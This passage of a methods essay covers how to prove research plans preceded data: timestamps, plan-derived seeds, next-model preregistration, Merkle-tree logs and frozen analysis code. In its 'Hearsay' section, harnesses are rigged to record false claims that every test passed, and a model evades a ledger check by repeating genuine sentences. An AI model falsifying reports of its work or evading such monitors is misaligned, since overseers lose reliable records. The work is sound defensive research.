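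The proof also takes time. *prereg* always sends frozen plans to OpenTimestamps, and according to its documentation, a plan usually reaches a Bitcoin block within a few hours. If Xiao had used it and still launched after twelve minutes, the block would probably have come after the launch, and the timestamp would not have shown that the plan came first. A researcher in a hurry can get a signed token before the launch and the Bitcoin proof later.

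| Evidence | Who could backdate the plan | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Date in a Git commit | The author | None against a dishonest author |
| Entry in a registry such as OSF | The registry's staff | Minutes or better |
| Signed token | The authority, or anyone who obtains its key | About a second |
| Linked timestamp | The service, until it next prints a link | Days, if the service is dishonest |
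| OpenTimestamps | Someone with more computing power than the rest of the Bitcoin network | A few hours |

### An earliest date for the data

Suppose a researcher runs an experiment on Monday, then on Tuesday writes and timestamps a plan to fit the results. On Friday the researcher publishes both and says that the experiment took place on Wednesday. The plan's timestamp is genuine. Timestamping the data on Wednesday would not help prove that the plan came first, because it would only show that the data existed by then.

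*prereg* records what the author had seen when the plan was frozen, on a scale from "nothing run" to "results seen". If the project also logs its runs with a companion tool, the author cannot claim to have seen less than the log shows. But this check misses unlogged runs, and Bitcoin confirms only the date of the plan, so readers must still trust the author's claim of "nothing run".

Proving that data were produced after a certain date requires something in them that nobody could have put there earlier. A photograph of a hostage with the day's newspaper works this way, because it cannot have been taken before the paper was printed. In an experiment, the plan itself can serve the same purpose as the newspaper.

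### Letting the plan set the randomization

*preRNG* (Mazor, Mazor and Mukamel, 2017) describes a way to prove that the plan came before the data in experiments that present events in random order. The researcher puts the hypotheses, design and analysis code into a protocol folder and computes the folder's SHA-256 hash, s. This hash seeds a pseudorandom number generator, a program that turns a starting value, the seed, into a long sequence of random-looking numbers. The same seed always gives the same sequence, which determines the order of events. If there are several participants, participant n gets the seed H(s || n).

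The order leaves a trace in the data. If the researcher edits the plan afterwards, its hash changes and produces a different order, which does not match the measurements. Readers can therefore check from the data that the plan came first, without needing an authority to vouch for the date.

Mazor and colleagues demonstrate this with a brain-imaging study. One participant lay in a scanner and repeatedly made a fist with her right or left hand, as an arrow told her. There were four runs of six minutes, each with ten right-hand and ten left-hand blocks in an order that the protocol folder determined. The hypothesis concerned the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps control movement. A verifier then checked the study in six steps:

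1. The verifier hashed the published folder and regenerated the order of the blocks.
2. Using that order, the verifier compared brain activity during right-hand and left-hand movements. The areas that control the hands showed up clearly.
3. The verifier added a few # symbols to the end of the analysis file and repeated the comparison. The new hash gave a different order, and the activity was weaker by orders of magnitude.
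4. The verifier plotted the signal over time at one point on each side of the brain. The peaks lined up with the regenerated order.
5. The verifier swapped one right-hand block with one left-hand block, in every possible way, and calculated whether any of the resulting orders explained the signal better. None did.
6. The verifier started from an arbitrary order and kept making whichever swap most improved the fit. In all four runs this search ended at the order from the folder.

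The study was about the cerebellum, but the verifier used the brain areas that control the hands. This is a sensible choice because nobody disputes that moving a hand activates those areas, so the check works whether or not the study's hypothesis is true.

Its strength depends on the number of possible orders. Ten right-hand and ten left-hand blocks can be arranged in 184,756 ways. With only one run, a researcher who already had the data could have written a new plan and made trivial edits until its hash gave the right order, which would take about that many tries, or a few seconds. Four runs have about 10^21 possible combinations, and a graphics card testing ten billion plans a second would need more than 3,000 years to find an exact match. Because brain signals are noisy, a cheat might get away with a near match, but near matches are also rare when there are enough events. Mazor and colleagues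 calculate that two random orders of 200 events, half of each kind, agree on more than 180 events with a probability below 2^−110.

When an experiment has too little randomness or none, *preRNG* suggests adding a short phase just for the check, such as a few flashes or finger movements in random order at the start of a scan. This is convincing when the phase and the main experiment are parts of one continuous recording. If they are separate files, a researcher could record the extra phase later and attach it to old data.

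### What the seed cannot stop

With this method, the data fit only one protocol folder, so a researcher can't write twenty plans for one dataset and choose among them afterwards. Ordinary hash commitments don't prevent this. The researcher can still run the same plan twenty times and publish the best recording, because the hash and the order are the same every time and all twenty recordings pass the check.

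Mazor and colleagues acknowledge this and offer a partial remedy for dropped participants. The seed for each participant can also depend on the previous participant's data. If the researcher leaves out participant 7, the remaining data no longer produce the order that participant 8 saw. The researcher could still test several people as participant 7 and keep the one with the best results before going on to participant 8. To limit this, the seed for each participant can include a public identifier of the next one, so that the researcher has to name people before testing them. A researcher can still drop participants from the end of the chain undetected, so the plan has to fix the number of participants. The researcher can also restart the whole chain, though repeating a brain-imaging study twenty times would be expensive.

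In experiments on language models, the order of the prompts does not affect the replies if a program sends each prompt separately. A researcher could therefore collect the replies first, write the plan afterwards and sort the saved replies into the order that the plan's hash requires. To prevent this, the seed has to change the prompts themselves. In an anchoring experiment, for example, it could set the exact number that each prompt mentions, so that saved replies would not fit a new plan.

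Even then, the researcher can explore first, write a plan around a prompt that works, and then collect new replies with the right seed. These replies come after the plan, but they come from the same model, so the researcher already had a good idea of the result.

### Preregistering for the next model

Thomas and colleagues avoid this problem by using a model that the researcher cannot have tried. The researcher develops the method on current models and preregisters it with a rule for which future models are eligible. The confirmatory analysis then uses the first eligible model released afterwards by any company. The rule has to be precise enough for a third party to apply. It can list model families and set a maximum price and a minimum benchmark score, and it should cover the case where an entirely new family appears.

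To measure how much this helps, Thomas and colleagues used two tasks with known answers. In one, a model judged whether each of 100 peer reviews was written by AI. All the reviews dated from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, so the true share was taken to be 0%. In the other, a model read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. The later day had fewer in about half the pairs, so a claim that a diet programme had worked between the two days would be false.

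The team ran both tasks on 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, with 11 configurations that varied the prompt, the randomness of the answers and the number of items per request. Some prompts favoured the desired answer, such as by describing the diet programme as promising. A configuration counted as a successful hack if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or if it labelled the later day as lower in calories in at least 53% of the pairs. For each hack, the team checked whether the same configuration also worked on the next model released.

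| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| Successful hacks among all usable results | 23 of 197 (12%) | 44 of 184 (24%) |
| Hacks that failed on the next model | 17 of 23 (73.9%) | 32 of 44 (72.7%) |
| Hacks that carried over | 6 of 23 (26%) | 12 of 44 (27%) |

In the diary task, a configuration that had worked on one model worked on the next 27% of the time, compared with an average of 24% across all configurations and models. Searching for a hack on the old model therefore gave the researcher almost no advantage on the new one. In the review task, hacks carried over about twice as often as expected by chance, so the researcher kept some of the advantage.

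The diary result is less impressive than it looks, though, because the threshold is low. A model that answered by tossing a coin would reach 53 out of 100 about 31% of the time, and a lucky result usually disappears on a fresh test. Thomas and colleagues note that statistical significance would require 59%. Only two of the 184 results reached that, both from Gemini 3.1 Pro. Neither configuration reached 59% on the next model, which is encouraging, but two cases are very few.

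The team also followed its own protocol. It preregistered the experiment on AsPredicted on 25 March 2026, and xAI released the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, six days later. Seven configurations had hacked the previous model, GPT 5.4, and six of them failed on Grok 4.20. The formula that the team uses for its other intervals gives a range of 49% to 97% for the true failure rate. The seventh, a diary configuration with very random answers, rose from 54% on GPT 5.4 to 58% on Grok 4.20.

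### The hacks that carried over

Ten of the twelve remaining failures in the diary task came from two configurations, one that showed the model a few worked examples and one that restricted it to its most likely words. The second passed the threshold on five releases in a row. In the review task, four of the six remaining failures came from requests that contained ten reviews each. A method that biases the results of many models in the same direction will probably do the same to the next one. Preregistration prevents the researcher from choosing a method for its results on the new model, but it can't correct a bias that old and new models share.

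A strategic researcher could look for such configurations. Thomas and colleagues tested two ways to find them, choosing either the configuration with the strongest result on the latest model or the one that had worked most often so far. At least 60% of the hacks still failed. When the eligible models all came from one company, at least half failed, though the numbers were small.

Waiting for a newer model would not be enough without committing to a method. Four of the six models released after the preregistration had at least one configuration that produced a false result, so a researcher free to search the configurations would have found one. The protocol's drawbacks also seem small. When the team built real differences into the diary data, the next model detected them about as often as a second test on the same model did. The median wait for a new model was about ten days, although no eligible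 model came out for seven weeks in the winter of 2025–26.

Two gaps remain. Company staff and outside testers may use a model for weeks before its public release, so the protocol binds only people without early access. After the release, a researcher can also run the committed configuration twenty times and report the best run. Most of the 11 configurations used the setting that makes answers least random, which reduces the gain from repeated runs, but a study that needs varied answers can't use that setting.

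### Seeds from a public source

When the plan alone determines the seed, the researcher can compute the seed as soon as the plan is finished. This is harmless in a brain-scanning experiment, because the data do not exist yet. It is a problem when the seed decides which 1,000 of 10,000 stored records a program will analyse, because the researcher can add a space to the plan, compute the new seed, look at the new result and repeat. If there is no real effect, about one seed in twenty gives a significant result, and the plan that produced it still passes every check.

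A public randomness source closes this gap. NIST, the American standards institute, publishes 512 random bits every minute, and a group of universities and companies runs another source, called drand. The researcher writes a plan that specifies which future value the study will use, such as the first one NIST publishes after noon on a given day, and then publishes and timestamps a commitment to that plan, c. When the value, v, appears, the researcher computes the seed as H(c || v). The commitment predates v, and data that depend on the seed can only be produced after v appears, so readers have a latest date for the plan and an earliest date for the data.

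The plan must state in advance which value it will use, because a source that publishes every minute offers 1,440 seeds a day to choose from. The researcher also has to leave enough time for the timestamp, a few hours if it depends on Bitcoin. Readers have to trust that the source's operators did not reveal the value early. Hashing values from two unrelated sources together makes this safer, since a cheat would have to learn both in advance.

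For language models, the best use of such a seed is to draw new test items. In an anchoring experiment, it could pick 200 questions from a pool of many thousands. A prompt that had worked only because of the particular questions in the pilot would probably fail on the new ones, but a prompt that biases the model on every question would still succeed. A study can also preregister for the next model, which gives some protection against that second kind of prompt.

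### Which experiments can use these methods

| Experiment | Seed from the plan | Seed from a public source | Next model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New measurements on people or equipment | Yes, if the order affects the data | Yes, on the same condition | No |
| A language model that labels or rates texts | Only if the seed changes the prompts | Yes, to draw new texts | Yes |
| A claim about one released model | Only if the seed changes the prompts | Yes, to draw new questions | No |
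| Training a new model | Weak, because the researcher can search for a good seed | Yes | No |
| Reanalysis of existing data | Weak, for the same reason | Only to choose a subset | Only if a language model processes the data |

The next-model method suits studies that use a language model to measure texts, because their claims are about the texts and any good model should work. It also suits claims about language models in general. It can't test whether GPT 5.4 in particular shows anchoring, because a result from Grok 4.20 would be evidence about a different model.

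Training a model depends on random starting values, which a seed can set. Xiao's CAD study could have used a public source of random numbers to choose its 400 programs and set its starting values during the twelve minutes between the freeze and the launch. Readers could then have checked the draw, and anyone willing to pay for the computing could have repeated the training.

These methods offer little proof when the data already exist. Researchers can use a seed to choose which part of an old survey to analyse, but they may have read the whole survey years ago. In that case, someone else has to hold back part of the data. When data are easy to produce, as with a released language model, the seed shows that the published run came after the plan, but readers still need a record of the other runs.

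## Logs that cannot be quietly rewritten

A researcher could carry out one plan twenty times and report only the best result. A complete record of runs would expose this, provided the researcher can't remove the other nineteen from the record. Keeping the record in an append-only log makes it tamper-evident, because people can add entries but can't change or remove them without being noticed.

### Hash chains

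The simplest append-only log is a hash chain, in which each entry contains the hash of the one before, as in Haber and Stornetta's linked timestamps. Here is a log of three runs of the same experiment:

| Entry | Text | Hash of the previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run 1, seed 17, p = 0.31 | none | h₁ |
| 2 | Run 2, seed 18, p = 0.44 | h₁ | h₂ |
| 3 | Run 3, seed 19, p = 0.02 | h₂ | h₃ |

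Suppose the researcher later changes the second result to "crashed, no result". The edited entry no longer hashes to h₂, but entry 3 still contains h₂, so anyone who recomputes the chain finds a break between entries 2 and 3. Deleting entry 2 also leaves a break, because entry 3 then follows an entry whose hash is h₁. The researcher can repair the chain by writing the new hash into entry 3, but then the last hash is no longer h₃.

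This repair takes seconds, as it does in a Git history, so a researcher who keeps the log private can rebuild it without the failed runs and hand over a chain that passes every check. Removing entries from the end requires no repair. The chain protects entries only up to the latest hash that someone else holds. If a journal received h₃ after the third run, the researcher can't change any of the first three entries without creating a mismatch with the journal's copy. The researcher also has to publish hashes often enough, because someone who publishes hourly could run a 30-second experiment 120 times between publications and log only the best run.

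### Merkle trees

Long chains are slow to check. To confirm that the first of a million entries is still in the chain, a reader needs a hash for every later entry, about 32 megabytes in all. A Merkle tree cuts this to 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, by hashing the entries in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, and so on until a single hash, the root, covers the whole log.

Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *RFC 9162*, a specification for public logs of website certificates, illustrate this with a tree of seven entries. Here it is with runs of an experiment in place of certificates. Each letter stands for a hash:

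```
               root
             /      \
           k          l
         /   \      /   \
        g     h    i     j
       / \   / \  / \    |
      a   b c   d e   f  |
      |   | |   | |   |  |
run   1   2 3   4 5   6  7
```

The hash of run 1 is a = H(0 || run 1), and the hash above the first pair is g = H(1 || a || b). The leading 0 or 1 distinguishes the two kinds of hash, so nobody can pass off a joined pair of hashes as a logged run.

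An inclusion proof shows that a given entry is in the tree. For run 4, it consists of the three hashes c, g and l:

1. The reader hashes run 4 to get d.
2. The reader combines c and d to get h.
3. The reader combines g and h to get k.
4. The reader combines k and l, and compares the result with the published root.

Each step doubles the number of entries covered, so a million entries need about 20 hashes of 32 bytes.

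A consistency proof shows that a later log still contains everything in an earlier one. Suppose a reader saved the root when the log held only runs 1 to 3. The operator later sends c, d, g and l. The reader recomputes the old root from g and c, then the new root from all four. If they match the saved and current roots, the first three runs are unchanged and in the same order. For a log of n entries, the proof contains at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1 hashes, which is 21 for a million entries.

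Neither proof shows how many runs belong to a particular study. A reader worried about selective reporting needs that number, and has to download the entries and count them to get it. This is practical for most experiments, so the compact proofs matter mainly when many laboratories share a log or when every call to a model is an entry.

### The model of web certificates

The largest deployment of Merkle-tree logs is Certificate Transparency. A website proves its identity to browsers with a certificate signed by a certificate authority. If an authority mistakenly issues a site's certificate to an impostor, the impostor can pose as that site, and before these logs existed the owner would usually not have noticed. Authorities now submit their certificates to public logs and get signed receipts. Chrome and Apple's browsers reject certificates without enough receipts, and site owners watch the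 logs for certificates they didn't request. Laurie and colleagues explain that the logs ensure victims can find a bad certificate but do not stop an authority from issuing one.

The logs also make accidental damage detectable. In *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK*, Ayer (2021) describes a single bit flip in the Yeti 2022 log, probably caused by faulty hardware or a cosmic ray. Ayer's monitoring program downloaded 65,569,149 entries and found that their root differed from the one the operator had signed. Ayer traced the fault to entry 65,562,066, whose hash was not in the tree. After the operator reported that one bit had shifted, Ayer tried flipping each bit of the correct hash and found the one that made it fit. The operator couldn't repair the log, because it had already published the wrong root and nobody can construct an entry to match a given hash. Van Pelt (2025)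 closed another log after a software bug put wrong data into two of its entries (*Retire halloumi2026h2*).

In a later talk, *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, Ayer counted 23 failures between 2016 and 2025, 16 of them fatal to the log. Only one came from a security breach. In six cases, a log issued a receipt for a certificate but never added the certificate. Ayer recommends that a log store its new signed root before it issues the receipt. Experiment logs need the same rule, so that a run cannot start until its launch is safely recorded. Browsers also require receipts from at least two logs, in case one fails, and researchers could do the same.

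Cost should not be an obstacle, because an experiment log would be far smaller than a Certificate Transparency log. *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) reports that Let's Encrypt, a large certificate authority, was paying almost a million dollars a year to run logs of the original 2013 design, and was replacing them with a cheaper design that serves the tree as ordinary files. *Building a Transparent Keyserver* (Valsorda) describes adding a log to a small web service in fewer than 500 lines of code.

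A more serious problem is that researchers can leave a failed run out of the log, because they never have to show it to anyone. People have little reason to keep a certificate out of the logs, since browsers reject unlogged certificates. Journals could demand log receipts as browsers do, which would make researchers log every run they report, but researchers could still leave the other runs out of both the log and the paper.

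### Different logs for different readers

A dishonest operator can also keep two versions of a log. A laboratory might show a journal a log with three runs and its funder a log with twenty. Each version would have a valid root and valid proofs. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, known as a split view, and conclude that readers still have to trust the operator.

Readers could detect a split view by comparing roots, but few will, so witnesses do it for them. A witness is an outside server that stores the last root it signed for each log and signs a new one only if the operator supplies a consistency proof from the old root to the new. According to Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, one honest witness is enough to show that a log only grows. Ruling out a split view requires several, because the operator could show each version to a different witness.

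Readers can require a minimum number of witness signatures, but dishonest witnesses may sign two conflicting versions of the log. A post on the Sigsum mailing list, where developers of one such log discuss its design, gives an example with 15 witnesses, four of them dishonest. The operator shows one version to six honest witnesses and the other to the remaining five. With the four dishonest signatures added, the versions have ten and nine signatures. If readers require ten, only one version can pass, and the 11 honest witnesses can still approve an honest log without the other four. With five dishonest witnesses, no threshold can both rule out a second version and let the honest witnesses approve a log on their own.

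Witness networks are still new. Transparency.dev describes 15 dedicated devices held by custodians in different places, but a single team at Google runs them all, so they are less independent than 15 separately run witnesses would be. In the first half of 2026, Google and an independent operator, IPng, were still preparing their production witnesses. Until more witnesses exist, a laboratory can also send its roots to a journal and a timestamping service.

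An operator can also show readers an old root that omits recent entries. A laboratory could present its log as it stood on the day of a success, leaving out three later failed repetitions. Valsorda overlooked this at first, then fixed it with 15 more lines of code that check the date on the witnesses' signatures.

A public log can keep the research secret if each entry is a commitment with a nonce. Competitors then see only that a laboratory launched, say, 20 runs, and when. This limits selective opening, because if the laboratory opens only one entry, the other 19 remain visible. Researchers should keep personal data out of the entries themselves, since nobody can delete them later.

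### What to record

A log helps against selective reporting only if it includes the runs that researchers would rather leave out:

| Event | What to record | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | Run number, time, and hashes of the plan and code, all before the run starts | Runs that the researcher never reports |
| Configuration | Model version, full prompt, settings and analysis options | A search through prompts or models |
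| Seed | The value and where it came from | A search for a lucky seed |
| Model call | Request, raw reply and number of retries | Retrying until a reply suits the hypothesis |
| Failure | Error message and any partial output | "Crashes" that happen mostly after bad results |
| Abort | Who or what stopped the run, and which results were visible by then | Stopping when the results look bad |
| Data access | Which file, its hash, which account and when | Looking at the data before finishing the plan |

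The software has to write a log entry before each run starts. If it writes one only when a run finishes, a researcher can watch the results come in, stop the program and leave no trace. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026), a preregistered study of how reliably language models measure things, applied this rule to every model call. Its software wrote one entry before each attempt and another after it, so an interrupted call left only the first. An interrupted run could resume only if its log exactly matched the beginning of the frozen plan, so a researcher couldn't add extra calls and then continue the run.

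*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes an AI research agent that also logs what each call cost and every instruction from a person. Logging the instructions is useful because a person may steer the agent after seeing a result. Data access belongs in the log too, because this agent's instructions forbade it to read the folders of earlier runs, but nothing blocked it from doing so. The agent also keeps these records in its own directory under version control, which offers little protection unless someone outside holds a copy of the hashes.

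Current proposals for peer review would not catch runs that authors leave out. *Position* (2026) suggests that authors submit the logs of their machine-learning experiments for reviewers to compare with the paper. This could expose invented numbers, but authors would submit logs only for the experiments behind their claims.

Tools that seal the logs of AI agents have the same limit. *NovaFabric* (2026) signs the record of an agent's whole session, timestamps it and adds it to a Merkle-tree log. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) hashes each event it receives and publishes roots on a blockchain. Completeness is explicitly not a goal, and the tool can't detect events that never reach the recorder.

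### The Hearsay study

An AI agent's record normally comes from its harness, the software that runs the agent and passes on its tool calls. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined whether someone who was not present can check that record.

They first looked at 16 agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. None had one. Three kept an append-only log written by the framework itself, and the other 13 kept no such log. A language model made these judgements from the source code and had to cite a file and line for each. A model from a second company agreed on 15 of the 16 and also found no framework that qualified. The audit left out products without public source code, such as Claude Code.

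The team then tested whether a hash chain would help. They added one to the record kept by aider, a coding harness, and modified aider to write false entries. In 14 runs, aider left out a reply from the model. In another 14, it added a paragraph the model had never produced, which claimed that every test had passed. The hash chain verified on all 28 runs because nobody had changed the records after aider wrote them. A hash chain can detect later changes, but not whether a record was true when it was written.

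Records can also be incomplete without any tampering. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call per reply. When a model sends several, the harness rejects the reply, prompts the model again and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of runs, 19 of 28 records lacked calls that the model had made, and nothing in those records showed that calls were missing. An experimenter who relied on them would undercount what the agent had tried.

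Careful reading does not reliably detect changed records. The team removed, altered or added one message in each of 115 records. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the changed records and 5% of the originals. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 85% of the changed records, but also 42% of the originals. Groups of three human readers, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the changed records and 10% of the originals. When the team asked directly whether records were faithful, Sonnet doubted 7 of the 14 with a missing reply and 5 of 13 faithful ones, a difference too small to be useful.

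### A second record outside the harness

A harness has to call the model and act on its surroundings, so Dai and colleagues placed a second recorder at those two points. It logs every request and reply, every process that starts and every file that changes in a ledger that the harness can't write to. A program then compares the ledger with the harness's own record. It treats anything missing from the record as an omission, and anything found only in the record as an invention or an alteration. The program skips a few kinds of text that harnesses legitimately write themselves.

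| Test | Alterations found | Unaltered records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| aider modified to write falsely | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| First model, rules written using these records | 98 of 115 | Not measured |
| Second model, exemptions extended after reading the records | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |
| Third model, all rules committed first | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| Third model, two more harnesses, same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

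The results for the third model, GPT-5.5, are the most convincing because the team committed to the rules and exemptions before the first run. For the second model, the program would have flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered records under the exemptions named beforehand. The team reduced this to one by adding exemptions after reading the records, which could have fitted the rules to that particular set. For GPT-5.5, the program still flagged none of the 84 unaltered records as containing invented or altered text. It reported omissions in 15, but SWE-agent really had dropped those calls. Every record failed when the team compared it with the ledger of a run on a different task, so the rules were not simply too lenient.

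The last row is slightly weaker because the scoring script registered for one of the two harnesses misread its database, and the team corrected this after seeing the result. Without the correction, the count would be 47 of 56.

The team also gave a language model the rules and the ledger and asked it to add text that would escape detection. All 65 attempts with new text failed, but all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from the same record succeeded, because the program checked only whether the sentence appeared in the ledger, not how often. A one-line fix stopped all 50 attempts in the second round but also flagged a few more honest records.

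In the hardest case, the team modified a harness to replace a failing test's output with a pass before the output reached the model or the ledger. The ledger then recorded the false result as part of the harness's next message to the model. But it also recorded the exit code, a number that a program returns to show whether it succeeded. The exit code exposed the false result in all 11 runs where it occurred, with no false alarms in 14 normal runs. However, an exit code can show that a test failed, but not that someone changed an effect size from 0.1 to 0.4 in the output.

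The method adds about a millisecond to each model call, and the ledger needs only slightly more storage than the records it checks, although the team's own version used almost three times as much. The team tested the method on coding tasks of at most seven minutes, with one change per record. The results probably carry over to research agents that work through the same kinds of harness, but the team did not test a researcher who leaves out an entire run. The ledger would expose the omission only if the run took place inside the monitored system.

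### Who should keep the second record

Dai and colleagues assume that whoever operates the ledger is honest. In an experiment, the operator may be the researcher, who could rewrite both accounts. The second record should therefore come from someone who gains nothing from the result. Three candidates already keep records for their own purposes:

| Keeper | What its record can show | What it misses |
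|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Every call from an account, with the text if the provider stores it | Other accounts and providers, models on private machines, and analysis of the replies |
| Compute scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to shared machines | When each job ran, for how long, and its exit code | Several configurations within one job, and work on other machines |
| Data store | Every read or download, with the account and time | Anything done with a downloaded copy |

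The provider's copy is the most detailed. For GPT-5.5 on the first three harnesses, Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 calls, and every one matched the ledger exactly. For the two harnesses added later, the provider returned copies of only about three-quarters of the calls. The team requested each copy by its identifier, which confirms that the listed calls are genuine but would not reveal calls left off the list, such as those from 19 failed runs. To reveal omissions, the provider would have to report every call from the account, or at least the number of calls. The provider's invoice could serve as a rough check. If a log records the cost of each call, as in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, a reader can add up the costs and compare the total with the invoice. If a researcher made twenty runs at a dollar each but logged only one, $19 would be unexplained.

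A researcher can evade this check by using a second account or by running an open-weight model on their own computer. A scheduler's record helps when the experiment needs a large shared cluster, because the researcher can't easily repeat such a run elsewhere, but it does little for jobs that fit on a laptop. Combining the records closes some gaps, since a researcher who hides the model calls may still have to read the data from a store that logs every access. The records are less independent when one organisation keeps them all, so an AI company that tests its own model on its own cluster with its own data needs an outside party to hold at least one of them.

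All three can miss a search through many analyses of the same data. The *p-hacking-skills* package ran its 25,920 specifications in about twelve seconds. On a cluster, that run could appear as one download and one successful job, with no model calls.

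## Analysis plans written as code and frozen before the data are seen

A researcher can try thousands of analyses of the same data without the logs showing it. This gains them nothing if the plan allows only one analysis, but few plans are that specific. Most researchers write plans in prose, and a prose description usually fits several analyses.

For example, the anchoring plan shown earlier excludes replies that contain no number, but it doesn't specify how to score a reply such as "between 4,000 and 5,000 kilometres". The researcher could use the first number, the second or their average and still follow the plan.

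Researchers who record brain activity have many more analysis choices. *Variability in Preprocessing and Analysis of the Error‐Related Negativity* (2026) examined 202 studies of a signal that appears just after a person makes a mistake. Apart from two studies of data from the same project, no two processed the recordings in exactly the same way. The studies used 163 different combinations of the core cleaning steps alone. A plan to use "standard preprocessing" would be consistent with nearly all of these methods.

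### How often papers depart from their plans

Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, collected the 38 plans behind articles that *Psychological Science* published with a preregistration badge between 2015 and 2017. They excluded four because they could not tell which document was the final version, and seven because basic details were missing. Six of those seven included no statistical analysis.

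Of the 27 studies that remained, two followed their plans completely and one disclosed every deviation. The other 24 (89%) had at least one deviation that the article did not fully disclose. Three parts of the plan caused most of the trouble:

| Part of the plan | Studies that disclosed all deviations | Studies with undisclosed deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Sample size | 6 of 27 | 5 of 27 |
| Exclusion criteria | 5 of 27 | 12 of 27 |
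| Statistical analysis | 5 of 27 | 13 of 27 |

Some of these deviations were trivial. One team planned to test 80 children, recruited an extra one by mistake and disclosed it. But the count favours vague plans, because Claesen and colleagues recorded a deviation only when the plan and the article clearly conflicted. One team had listed possible predictors for a regression without saying which it would use, so any model it chose from that list would have counted as following the plan.

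Later studies found much the same. *The potential of preregistration in psychology* (Van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) compared 300 psychology studies with their plans and found frequent undisclosed deviations, with no improvement over time. Plans written with more comprehensive templates were usually easier to carry out as described. Peter Clayson's team analysed 92 published brain-recording studies and found that only 15 (16%) fully followed their plans, according to The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy*. Clayson doesn't suspect fraud, and thinks busy researchers give small deviations little attention. *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* found that four manuscripts, 28% of a small sample, either had no deviations or disclosed them all.

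Plans this loose may not restrain researchers much. *Preregistration in practice* compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar studies that were not. If preregistration had curbed p-hacking, the preregistered studies should have had fewer positive results and smaller effects, but the comparison found neither. This is fairly weak evidence, since researchers who preregister may differ from others in many ways, such as how carefully they choose their hypotheses.

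### Turning the plan into a program

A computer can't run an ambiguous instruction, so writing the plan as a program forces the researcher to make these choices early. Lakens and DeBruine (2021) proposed writing hypothesis tests in a form a computer can evaluate, and built scienceverse, a prototype for the programming language R. In a tutorial from the same year, *Reproducible Research in R*, Peikert, van Lissa and Brandmaier described "preregistration as code", in which the researcher preregisters the analysis program itself.

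The procedure has six steps:

1. Write the whole analysis as a program that reads the raw data and prints a verdict.
2. Run it on simulated data, both with and without an effect.
3. Record the exact version of every piece of software it uses.
4. Hash all of this, and publish and timestamp the hash.
5. Collect the data and run the program once.
6. Report the verdict that the program prints.

Here is a simplified program for the anchoring experiment. It computes an index for each question by dividing the difference between the average replies to the high and low anchors by the difference between the anchors.

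```
if either condition does not have exactly 200 replies:
    print INCONCLUSIVE and stop

drop replies that contain no number
from every other reply, take the first number
if either condition lost more than 20 replies:
    print INCONCLUSIVE and stop

effect = mean anchoring index over the five questions
low, high = 98% confidence interval for effect

if low > 0.10:         print SUPPORTED
else if high < 0.10:   print REFUTED
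else:                  print INCONCLUSIVE
```

The 98% interval leaves a 1% chance of error at each end, which matches the plan's threshold of p ≤ 0.01. The researcher also had to choose the smallest index that would count as anchoring, here 0.10. Without such a value, no result near zero could refute the hypothesis, because a nonsignificant result may mean only that the sample was too small.

Code settles which calculation the researcher will run, but not whether that calculation tests the hypothesis. Peikert and colleagues overstate this when they argue that code removes all the ambiguity of an ordinary preregistration. The plan still needs a short description in prose, because without one nobody can tell a bug from a deliberate choice.

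### Testing the plan on simulated data

The simulation shows how often the program would reach each verdict if the researcher knew the truth. Suppose the standard deviation of the replies is half the distance between the two anchors, and that every reply contains a number. The program would then give these verdicts:

| True index | Replies per condition | Supported | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
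| 0 (no anchoring) | 200 | Under 0.1% | 37% | 63% |
| 0.30 | 200 | 95% | Under 0.1% | 5% |
| 0 (no anchoring) | 800 | Under 0.1% | 95% | 5% |
| 0.30 | 800 | Over 99.9% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

With 200 replies, the plan would nearly always detect anchoring as strong as the weakest effects typically found in people. But if there were no anchoring, the plan would usually fail to refute the hypothesis. A researcher who learns this before the freeze can ask for 800 replies, which costs little with a language model. Adding 600 replies after an inconclusive result would deviate from the frozen plan.

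In *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) ran a simulation of this kind for a study of how programmers test code written by AI. Automatic tests decide whether a fix works, and some of them download software while they run. The team hypothesized that cutting off the internet would make the tests reject at least 3% of the fixes they had previously accepted. In the simulation, the study supported this hypothesis only 40 to 48% of the time if the true rate was exactly 3%, but 88 to 95% if it was 5%.

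In the real study, none of the 281 usable fixes failed, so the frozen rule returned "KILL", meaning the data did not support the hypothesis. However, 222 of those fixes ran under identical settings with and without the restriction, so the restriction could not have affected them. Zero failures among the other 59 is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 4.95%. Ding and colleagues therefore say the verdict gives no assurance of safety. A rule like the one in the anchoring program would have printed "inconclusive" if applied to those 59 fixes alone. A simulation of the decision rule reveals a problem like this only if its author thinks to include it.

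Simulated data can also be too tidy. If the simulated replies all look like "5000" but the real model writes "5,000", the analysis program may read the reply as 5 and still pass every test. To catch this, the researcher can also run the program on real replies to questions that the study will not use.

### Pinning the software

The same code can give different results in different software environments, so the freeze has to cover the environment too. In a second study, Ding and colleagues repeated 1,929 old evaluations of a coding agent, running each several times and taking the majority verdict. Replacing the stored software environments with newer builds changed 16 of these verdicts (0.83%). Half of the changes involved one project whose old and new builds had different versions of a testing tool, though the team did not establish that the tool was the cause.

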